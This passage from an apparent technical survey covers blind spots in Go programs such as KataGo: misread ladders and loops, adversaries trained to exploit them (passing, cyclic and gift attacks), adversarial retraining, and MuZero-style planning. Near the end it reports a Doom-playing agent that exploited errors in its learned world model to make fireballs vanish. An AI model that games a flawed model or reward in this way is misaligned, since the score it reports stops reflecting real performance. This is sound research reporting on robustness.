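When Wu removed these inputs and a few other Go-specific aids from a two-day training run, KataGo finished 161 Elo lower. That figure covers all the aids together, so it doesn't show how much the ladder code contributed.

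### Capturing races

In a capturing race, two opposing groups are cut off from safety, and each can survive only by capturing the other. In the simplest case, the players take turns filling each other's liberties. Suppose each group has five liberties and Black moves first. Black's fifth move fills White's last liberty, after White has made four moves. If White had one more liberty, White would win the race. An evaluator that miscounts by one liberty can therefore misjudge which group survives, and often who wins the game.

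Code for ladders does not settle these races, which may involve shared liberties and useful moves elsewhere. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, where Wu worked, lists large fights and unusual shapes as weaknesses of modern programs. It describes training KataGo on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a classical collection of Go problems. About 70% of the self-play games in that run started from positions in this problem, many taken from solutions people had proposed.

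*Igo Hatsuyôron 120* (2021) reports that people found a trick with three kos that still fooled a later version of the specially trained network. A ko is a place where the players can keep recapturing single stones. The network then received extra training on the position.

### Life-and-death problems with exact answers

A group lives if it has two eyes, which are separate points enclosed by its stones. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone played into either one would have no liberties. In a life-and-death problem, the solver has to work out whether a player can save a group.

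Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, used a program that answers such questions exactly. It follows each line until the stones are captured or are safe against any number of consecutive enemy moves. It also finds which part of the board matters, so it can ignore moves elsewhere. The program uses a network to choose which moves to try first, but the final answer does not depend on the network's scores.

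The program solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book within five minutes each, and Shih and colleagues examined seven of these in detail. In one, Black can live by letting White capture several stones and then capturing in return. After one move in the solution, the network gave White a score of 0.99 on a scale from −1 to +1, although Black was winning. In another, it scored a position 0.99 for Black when White was winning, and the search lowered that score to −0.95.

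Search corrected these values because the lines reached positions where the result was certain. Shih and colleagues suggest that the network had seen too few examples of the patterns in training. In another problem, the network's values were wrong after the first two moves of the solution but right from the third onwards.

The network's priors were only sometimes a good guide. In the second problem above, the surprising winning move had the second-highest prior, at 11%. In another problem, the network preferred a move that also worked but took longer to prove, and the search spent about 300,000 visits on it. For one problem, the book gives a single correct first move, and the solver found another.

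These results concern a small network trained for life-and-death problems, not KataGo. A strong amateur chose the seven problems because they were interesting, so they don't show how often the network fails. The 23 unsolved problems may include some where search could not overcome the network's mistakes.

### Endgames where longer searches did worse

*Analysing KataGo* used a different exact solver on Go endgames and found that longer searches sometimes did worse. The hardest test positions came from 22 problems in which White wins by half a point with perfect play. As the number of visits increased from 100 to 102,400, the success rate of KataGo's stronger network rose and then fell. A much weaker network improved steadily but solved only about 60% of the hardest problems.

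In one position, KataGo switched to a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then to a losing move in longer searches. It gave winning and losing moves similarly high chances throughout, so small changes in the averages could reverse its choice. These puzzles depend on tiny differences between moves, which matter less in most games because the margin is larger.

### Adding stones that should not matter

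Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for blunders by adding one or two stones to positions from recorded games. They placed the stones inside territory that already belonged to one side, where an extra stone should achieve nothing. A stone qualified if it changed the winning chances estimated by KataGo's 40-block network, searching with 800 visits, by no more than 10 percentage points.

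An altered position counted as a success if the tested program chose a sound move in the original position but one that lost at least 50 percentage points in the altered position. Lan and colleagues found such a blunder in 92 to 97% of games for each of four programs playing without search. They then tested KataGo with search on 19 games.

| Visits per move | Games with a blunder, one added stone | Games with a blunder, up to two added stones | Average number of positions KataGo evaluated per game |
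|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% | 18,347 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 3,309 |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 6,666 |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 12,466 |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 89,512 |

KataGo was easier to fool with very small searches, while 50 visits offered some protection. In one altered position, KataGo with 50 visits still saved four of its own stones instead of killing a large white group, because the killing move's prior was too low.

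The percentages are the share of games in which KataGo blundered in at least one of a great many altered positions, so they do not mean that it usually blundered when a stone was added. The search budgets were also well below the roughly 128 playouts at which KataGo becomes superhuman.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of cases. They could identify all the bad moves as losing when the program had played without search, but only 70% of them when it had used search.

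Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the stones on the board, and in these positions the recent moves make it look as if KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could also win more easily, for example by making it resign.

Results from Lan and colleagues partly support this objection. They found that the programs relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged the network's priors with those from a reordered history, the attack's success rate without search fell from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with up to two. The misleading history therefore explains some of the blunders, but most games remained vulnerable after this correction.

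### A simple plan, mirror Go and difficult openings

Wang and colleagues built a position by hand that Black can always win. Black has several separate groups and needs to join them to surround and capture a large white group. Whenever White plays between two of the groups, Black must connect them at once. When White plays elsewhere, Black can connect any two groups that are still separate. A human can follow this rule easily, but when KataGo played itself from this position, it lost 40% of its games as Black.

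Wang and colleagues suspect that the position is difficult because Black must follow the plan without a single mistake. If Black had to make 20 correct replies and got each one right 97.5% of the time, it would lose about 40% of the games. However, the position looks nothing like one from a normal game, so the program would be unlikely to reach it.

Mirror Go is easier to produce in a real game, since one player only has to copy the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Programs do not normally train against it. It wins occasionally, but in a long game the program has many chances to play a good move that also breaks the symmetry.

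Some openings cause more trouble, such as the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner sequence named after the professional Mi Yuting, which requires unusual moves that a program may hardly consider. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, lightvector describes some of its lines as blind spots even for AI programs. KataGo's developers added a large collection of variations to its training. *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks that took 5 to 10% of their starting positions or "hints" from outside self-play. A hint makes the search examine an unexpected good move more deeply, but the program still plays out the game itself.

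### Finding the flaw before fixing it

People noticed the mistakes with ladders, the Flying Dagger and the *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem before supplying code or training positions to correct them. Wang and colleagues point out that this approach cannot fix an unknown flaw, and that some known flaws are too hard to fix with hand-written code. After trained opponents exploited KataGo's handling of cyclic groups, its developers also added training positions containing them, but *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a different attack later won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits.

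General improvement can remove some flaws without anyone identifying them. Leela Zero's 40-block network judged xela's test ladder correctly without any ladder code. Larger networks still made ladder mistakes, though, as the later network's blind spot shows.

Selecting training positions automatically can also help. The regret-based method of Tsai and colleagues needs no list of known weaknesses, though it can miss errors that both sides share. In 9×9 Go, it favoured positions 20 to 39 moves into the game early in training, then shifted towards earlier positions as the program improved.

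Lan and colleagues' search for blunders is also automatic, but it needs a more reliable evaluator than the program under test. They checked KataGo against a longer KataGo search, which they helped by making it consider the best move from the original position. The method can't detect a mistake that the longer search also makes.

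## Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Altered positions can reveal a blind spot, but they don't show whether an opponent could reach it in a real game. To test that, researchers train adversaries that must start from an empty board and make legal moves.

### Approximate best response

The best response to a program is the strategy that scores highest against it. A program's exploitability is how much worse it scores against this strategy than it would if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can calculate this for Go, so Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) estimated it in *Approximate Exploitability* by training an approximate best response.

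Researchers froze the program under test and trained an adversary against it with AlphaZero's methods. On its own turns, the adversary searches for strong moves. On the program's turns, its search draws moves from the program's own policy prior, so it can plan to exploit mistakes that a good player would never make. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, two small games where the exact exploitability is known, this method found between 86% and 99.6% of it.

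In chess, the adversary beat a version of an AlphaZero-style program saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions with 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the adversary never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that chess programs are harder to exploit.

In Go, the adversary learned to beat the program at every search budget tested, although it took longer to find the exploit at larger budgets. It kept playing until the board was almost full. Then both sides passed, and the adversary won because the final count included its dead stones. Human players would have removed them and declared the program the winner.

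The program's search did not prevent this. Passing had a very low prior, so the search hardly examined it until the end of the game, and the value network then scored it as a certain win. In one game, the search lowered that score to 0.23, but passing already had so many visits that the program chose it anyway. Timbers and colleagues suspect that such boards appeared only at the start of the network's training, and that it later lost the ability to score them as losses. Wang and colleagues report that the method won 90% of games against the program without search and 65% against it with 800 visits.

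### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues used a similar method on KataGo. They started the adversary's network from random weights, partly so that it would learn to exploit weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player. The network loses nearly every game at first, but it can still learn from those games because, like KataGo's network, it also predicts things such as who will own each point.

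They also trained the adversary against stronger and stronger versions of KataGo. In the longer of their two main training runs, the adversary first played an early KataGo network without search, and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network, they let KataGo search, increasing the amount in steps from 2 visits to 131,072.

The adversary's search always assumed that KataGo would play without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns within the adversary's search, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, choosing one move could take about 2.5 million visits.

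### Winning by passing

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is much stronger. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. KataGo gets no points for areas that still contain the adversary's stones.

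KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. Wang and colleagues used a scoring system on which KataGo had trained and switched off its features for playing under human conventions, so the error did not come from unfamiliar rules.

A small search was enough to stop this adversary. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo had 8 visits per move, and it won no games when KataGo had 32. KataGo needs to look only a little way ahead to see that passing loses, because a second pass ends the game and the rules then give the search an exact result. The adversary also lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that was banned from passing before the outcome was settled.

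### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with this ban in place. The adversary learned to attack groups that form a loop. In the simplified position below, 16 black stones (●) form a ring around eight white stones (○), with more white stones outside.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | | ○ | ○ | | ○ | ○ | |
| **6** | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ |
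| **5** | ○ | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ○ |
| **4** | ○ | ● | ○ | | ○ | ● | ○ |
| **3** | ○ | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ○ |
| **2** | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ |
| **1** | | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | |

The ring's only liberty is d7, so White can play there and capture all 16 stones. If it is Black's turn, Black can play d4, the last liberty of the white stones inside, and capture them first. In real games the loop is larger, less regular, and takes much longer to close.

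In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

- **Moves 1 to 10:** The adversary plays poor opening moves, and KataGo soon puts its own winning chances above 90%.
- **Move 20:** The adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board that strong players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it stays near the edges and lets KataGo take the centre.
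- **Move 74:** It begins to use the "dead" stones to help surround the black stones around them. This takes more than 100 moves, during which KataGo's stones join up into a loop.
- **Move 189:** KataGo has a last chance to save the loop with a move that even someone who had played for a few months might find. It plays elsewhere.
- **After move 189:** The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot recover.

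KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of such a game. Its estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, David Wu says he believes the network has learned to count a group's liberties by moving along it in every direction until it reaches an end. A loop has no end, so the count keeps going round and includes the same liberties two or more times. Wu estimates that this method works on over 99.9% of natural game data. Some looped groups also survive for other reasons, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method.

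Wu calls this account an oversimplification, and says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that people are still not entirely sure why networks make the mistake. He mentions another rule of thumb that fails for loops. An eye is normally false, meaning it doesn't help the group live, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a loop, two eyes that look false can both be real.

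There is good evidence that the loop itself causes the error, whatever the exact mechanism. Wang and colleagues broke the loop in a position by changing the colour of one stone. The best moves and the fate of every group stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

### Win rates against longer searches

The cyclic adversary used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training and searched with only 600 visits per move. These are its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the ban on early passing:

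| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games at each of the two largest budgets, the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be.

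The lower win rates alone don't show that search helps KataGo judge loops correctly. The adversary plans for an opponent without search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also happen to form fewer loops when it searches longer. To separate these effects, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team chose ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more time on those positions.

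| KataGo's visits | Positions where it chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 (as in the original games) | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search did correct the evaluator here, but further training made the adversary's traps harder to find. When KataGo lost with the smaller search budget, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to prevent it. When KataGo used 10 million visits and lost to the fully trained adversary, the average was 8.4 moves, and the positions also offered a larger number of plausible moves.

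Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move and gave it a billion visits on each. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

A search with a billion visits can miss a capture about eight moves away. One likely reason is that several moves in the sequence have low priors. At the rate in the earlier PUCT example, where a plan with two such moves took about 360,000 visits, a plan with three would take about 216 million and one with four about 130 billion. Real priors vary from move to move, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the required number of visits grows. The evaluator also scores most positions along the way as almost certain wins for KataGo, which makes the search less likely to look further for a refutation.

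### How far KataGo's own search is to blame

KataGo builds the loop with its own moves. Even in ten games that the adversary lost, KataGo had completed a loop or was one stone short of completing it. This might suggest that its search favors loops because the network overrates them.

The evidence suggests that the opponent, rather than KataGo's search, is mostly responsible for the large loops. They are very uncommon in normal games, even though KataGo uses the same evaluator there and could try to build them. If its search favored loops, searching longer should also have made KataGo lose to the adversary more often, but it lost less often.

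The search fails mainly later, when KataGo needs to defend. Because the evaluator scores nearly every move as winning, the search has little basis for choosing the one that saves the group. An early, much weaker KataGo network did better than its successors against an intermediate version of the adversary. Wang and colleagues suggest that it survived because it played many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, and some of them happened to save the group.

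### Amateurs and human imitators

The adversaries are poor Go players. A novice on Wang's team beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The team also let the public play it on the Go server KGS, where it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level, after more than 2,300 games. It had no accurate model of its human opponents, but it also has little general skill.

Humans can learn the attack from the adversary's games. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, won 14 of 15 games without computer help against a KataGo bot run by someone else, which was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat almost anyone. In other games, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

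The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explains how to carry out the last stage. The player starts filling the liberties of the program's surrounding group, even if counting suggests that the program will win the race. The program often plays elsewhere instead of defending, and the player can ignore many of its threats while completing the capture.

The weakness extends beyond KataGo. The cyclic adversary trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which used large searches. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, cyclic attacks also work against the programs Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

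### Adding the attack to KataGo's training

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and none of its 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits.

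Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary began winning again with a slightly different loop. Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated the test in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) on later versions, when the share of special starting positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent. The table shows the retrained cyclic attacks.

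| KataGo version | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with a longer search |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Each row involves a different adversary with different training, so the rising win rates don't prove that KataGo became easier to exploit. They do show that protection against known attacks did not carry over to new ones. One adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% after Wu added positions from its games to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary in the last row, which uses a larger, oblong loop. Its training, including the earlier stages it built on, took about 9% as much computation as KataGo's.

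Tseng and colleagues also found the gift attack, which involves no loop. KataGo gives up two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one in return. But the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary has arranged its stones so that one of its dead groups then comes back to life, and KataGo loses heavily.

KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks the forbidden moves. Even without the rule, the gift would not have helped KataGo. This is the attack mentioned earlier that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. Longer searches made it less effective. After Wu had added examples of this attack too, it won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version at 512 visits.

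### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Adding positions by hand can only cover attacks that someone has already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

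With 256 visits per move, KataGo soon learned in each round to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on. It usually also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the final adversary, trained after KataGo's last round, won 59% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move and 42% when it had 65,536. This adversary still used a loop of stones with a smaller group inside.

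Two other adversaries had never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo. One leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture, then makes a threat that KataGo answers by filling its own last liberty. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The other begins by passing several times and builds a different loop. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore made some attacks, but not all, much less effective against longer searches.

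This protection made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With both using 4,096 visits, the original network won 66% of its games against the version from the ninth round, a lead of about 115 Elo. Training the adversaries took about 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways to generate attacks would let a program train against many more of them.

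Longer searches helped KataGo less against the strongest adversaries than in ordinary play. Both this version and those with hand-picked training positions needed more visits to beat their strongest adversary than to beat a copy of themselves with 512 visits. A human who took over from KataGo could usually have saved the loop easily by capturing the stones inside it.

### A vision transformer

All the programs known to have this weakness probably use convolutional networks, which might count liberties locally and miss the loop. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a vision transformer from scratch through self-play. A vision transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer. They estimate that theirs plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

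The transformer had the same weakness. The original cyclic adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer with 512 visits. After further training, an adversary won 78% of its games against the transformer with 65,536 visits. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and did not decline as its play improved.

This result rules out convolution as the sole cause, but Wu's explanation remains possible because a transformer could learn the same faulty way of counting. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn to judge these groups. A much deeper transformer or another design might still solve the problem.

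### What remains unsolved

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the looped positions it used to get wrong, mainly because of the extra examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved. The outcome of a capturing race can depend on shared liberties, the sizes of eyes, kos and how three or four groups interact. A large loop can combine with any of these, so he expects the network to keep misevaluating some configurations however many examples it is trained on.

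Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. Shin Jin-seo's wins against KataGo in July 2026 don't show whether the attack still works, because he did not use it.

All these adversaries trained against a program that stayed the same. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could instead keep learning during the attack, so that an exploit might stop working before the adversary had perfected it.

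## Planning with a learned model of the environment

When KataGo's search reaches the move that captures its loop of stones, the program applies the rules and removes them, whatever its network predicted. MuZero searches through predicted positions without applying the rules, so its search can also go wrong by favouring a line of play that could never happen.

### How MuZero plans without the rules

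Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three functions:

- The representation function turns the current position and recent ones into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
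- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a value and a policy prior, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

The tree search works much as before, with hidden states in place of positions. Each visit calls the dynamics function once to add a new state and the prediction function once to score it.

MuZero learns all three functions together from games it has really played. Suppose a stored game continues from some position with five particular moves. The program encodes the position once, then applies the dynamics function to the five moves in order, without looking at the board again. At each step it compares its predictions with what happened. Training reduces

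Σ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖², summed over k = 0 to 5,

where r, v and p are the predicted reward, value and prior after k moves, and each ℓ measures how far a prediction is from its target. The result of the game z and the visit shares π are the same targets as in AlphaZero's training, and u is the actual reward. Go and chess give no reward before the end of the game, so the first term drops out. Atari video games are long and give points along the way, so there z is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows.

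This formula does not require the hidden state to resemble the board. If a dead stone never affects the result, the hidden state can leave it out. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right rewards and values, even if its states look little like the real ones. Such a model does not have to predict irrelevant detail, such as every pixel of an Atari screen. But a detail that made no difference in the training games may matter in a line that the search explores later.

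MuZero also lacks two safeguards that AlphaZero gets from the rules. It checks move legality only at the root, and deeper in the tree it relies on the network to give illegal moves a low prior. When a line reaches the end of a game, AlphaZero stops and uses the true result. MuZero may search past the end and uses its predicted value even there, so no score in its tree is exact.

### Longer searches in Go and Atari

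In Go, planning with a learned model instead of the rules did little harm. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with 800 visits per move, which took about 0.1 seconds, and then let it search for up to 10 seconds. It kept getting stronger with more time and matched AlphaZero, which had a perfect model of the game, even in the longest searches. A 10-second search makes about 80,000 visits. If it considers three moves per position, it reaches about ten moves ahead, twice as far as MuZero was trained to predict.

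The results on 57 Atari games were different. MuZero had trained with 50 visits per move, and its average score rose only slightly as visits increased to about 100. With longer searches, the score stayed level or fell slightly. MuZero also played well with a single visit, when it follows its policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest two explanations: the model is probably less accurate in Atari than in Go, and by the end of training the policy network has already absorbed the benefits of search.

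In a test that helps separate these explanations, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced MuZero's learned model with the real simulator on seven tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban (*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*). With the learned model, a search of 625 visits scored a median of 4.7 percentage points below the normal budget of 10 to 50 visits, while longer searches with the simulator scored about 2 points above it. Model errors therefore seem to explain the decline, but longer searches added little even with a perfect model. Ms. Pacman was an exception. Its score more than doubled, partly because the simulator contains information the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

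### What planning contributes

Search can help MuZero compute training targets, choose actions during training, and play after training. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off across eight tasks, including 9×9 Go. In the table, 0% is the score of random weights and 100% is the score of full MuZero.

| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (targets from one step of look-ahead) | 46.7% |
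| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these and play after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Search after training mattered a great deal only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. In the other tasks, the trained network could do almost as well without it. Even during training, too many search visits made the final policy worse in many of the tasks.

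Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on a few mazes of a small Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped slightly up to 125 visits, after which scores fell sharply. With the real simulator, the gains were larger and scores did not begin to fall until 3,125 visits. Chess and Go programs were expected to show this rise and fall, but they mostly don't. The simulator predicted consequences correctly, so the fall with it must come from errors in the value network and prior. Scores fell earlier with the learned model because it also made errors in predicting consequences.

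Hamrick and colleagues got their worst results with a different method, breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and then picks the one with the highest value, ignoring the prior. Any amount of this search made play much worse than the policy network alone, even with the real simulator. They conclude that the value network makes larger errors on actions the agent rarely takes, and that breadth-first search exploits those errors.

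Most of these tasks have no opponent, which makes such errors more dangerous. If a planner considers four actions at each of four steps, it has 256 possible plans. If all of them are bad and it overrates each plan's outcome 1% of the time, independently, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one that looks good. If an opponent chose every second action and always picked the reply that scored worst for the planner, that chance would fall to about one in 10²⁹. Real errors are not independent, so the difference is smaller in practice, but without an opponent in the search, nothing exposes an overrated plan until the planner carries it out.

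### Where the model is accurate

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured the dynamics model's errors directly. They trained MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft, and play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

The model's predictions for the agent's own behaviour were almost perfect one or two steps ahead but got steadily worse with each further step. The errors grew even within the 5 or 10 steps on which the model had trained, so it was not value-equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data. Jinke He and colleagues also tested every possible sequence of four actions (eight on the pole task) and found that the model predicted rewards less accurately for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

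This limits how much planning can improve an agent. A better policy will often take actions that the current one avoids, and the model is least reliable for those actions. In the pole and landing tasks, a model saved early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the policy that the same agent used later. A deeper search won't find a better policy if the model scores it no higher than the current one.

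To test the dynamics model alone, Jinke He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model, and searched with and without the learned policy prior. With equal priors for all actions, the search had some success on the pole task and failed completely on the landing task and Breakout. With the learned priors, a long enough search beat the policy network on the pole and landing tasks but never in Breakout.

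This test was severe because, in the landing task, the random play could run for up to 128 steps in a model trained on 10, whereas MuZero normally uses its value network's estimate after far fewer. But it showed that the prior has a role it doesn't have in AlphaZero, which is to keep the search among actions whose consequences the model can predict. On the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that searches using the prior had smaller prediction errors. Since the prior loses influence as visits accumulate, longer searches may drift towards actions that the model predicts badly, which could contribute to the falling scores in the new mazes.

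### An agent that cheated inside its model

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, researchers call this danger model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. But even a tiny misranking counts, so the proof doesn't show that an agent must lose much reward. For a relaxed version of the definition, the paper derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid exploitation.

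*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play the video game Doom. The player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room and scores a point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network on them to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller of about 1,000 parameters entirely inside this learned model of the game.

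In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. Sometimes it moved in a way that made a forming fireball disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. Such tricks were easier to find because the controller also received the model's hidden state as input, which is like letting a player read the game's memory.

Ha and Schmidhuber made their learned model harder to exploit by adding randomness. The model predicts a range of possible next frames, and a temperature setting controls how widely the program samples from them. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in both the simulated game and the real one.

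| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in the learned one it trained in.

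The first row is only partly an example of exploitation, though it is often taken as the purest one. *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same work, reports that the monsters at this temperature never shoot, whatever the agent does, so the controller could survive without finding a flaw. The vanishing fireballs are clearer evidence that optimization found errors in the model.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their model only on random play, so the data included little of what a skilled player would do. For harder tasks, they propose a process similar to self-play: let the agent act in the real environment, add the results to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. If the agent relies on a trick that works only in the model, the new data will include examples of it failing.

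### Short rollouts

In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues retrained their model in this way and also limited the length of its rollouts, or sequences of predicted steps. If a model has a 1% chance of going badly wrong at each step, a 15-step rollout has an 86% chance of staying accurate, a 200-step rollout has a 13% chance, and a 500-step rollout has less than a 1% chance.

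Their mathematics gives a more general limit on the damage:

true return ≥ predicted return − 2γR(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4Rε_π/(1 − γ).

The return is the total reward, discounted by γ per step, and R is the largest possible reward. The model's error per step is ε_m, and ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Because of the squared term, the possible error in the return grows much faster than the length of the task. Suppose the policy has not moved, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε_m is 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the return is at most 10 and the formula allows an error of 1.8. With γ = 0.99, the return is at most 100 and the formula allows an error of 198, so it guarantees nothing. Janner and colleagues consider the formula too pessimistic, and found that models trained on more data also predicted better under new policies.

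Their method starts each rollout from a situation the agent has actually been in, predicts a few steps, and trains the policy on the results. For each step, it picks a model at random from an ensemble of separately trained models, so the policy gains little from an error that only one of them makes. This doesn't help if all the models make the same error.

On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the method worked best when rollouts lengthened from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were less useful, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from, although the task lasts up to 1,000 steps. On a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match what a leading method without a model achieved after 3 million.

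Janner and colleagues also checked for exploitation by comparing returns in the model with returns in the actual environment. The two agreed closely for the hopping robot, and across all their tasks the model tended to underestimate the actual return. If the agent had been exploiting the model, the model would have overestimated the return. So a learned model does not by itself cause exploitation, at least when rollouts are short and the agent keeps gathering new data.

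### When the agent cannot gather new data

Sometimes an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recordings, for example because trial and error with a real car or patient would be dangerous. The agent then can't test its plans in the real environment, so the model's mistakes stay uncorrected.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, handle this by charging the agent for uncertainty. They replace each predicted reward r with

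r − λu,

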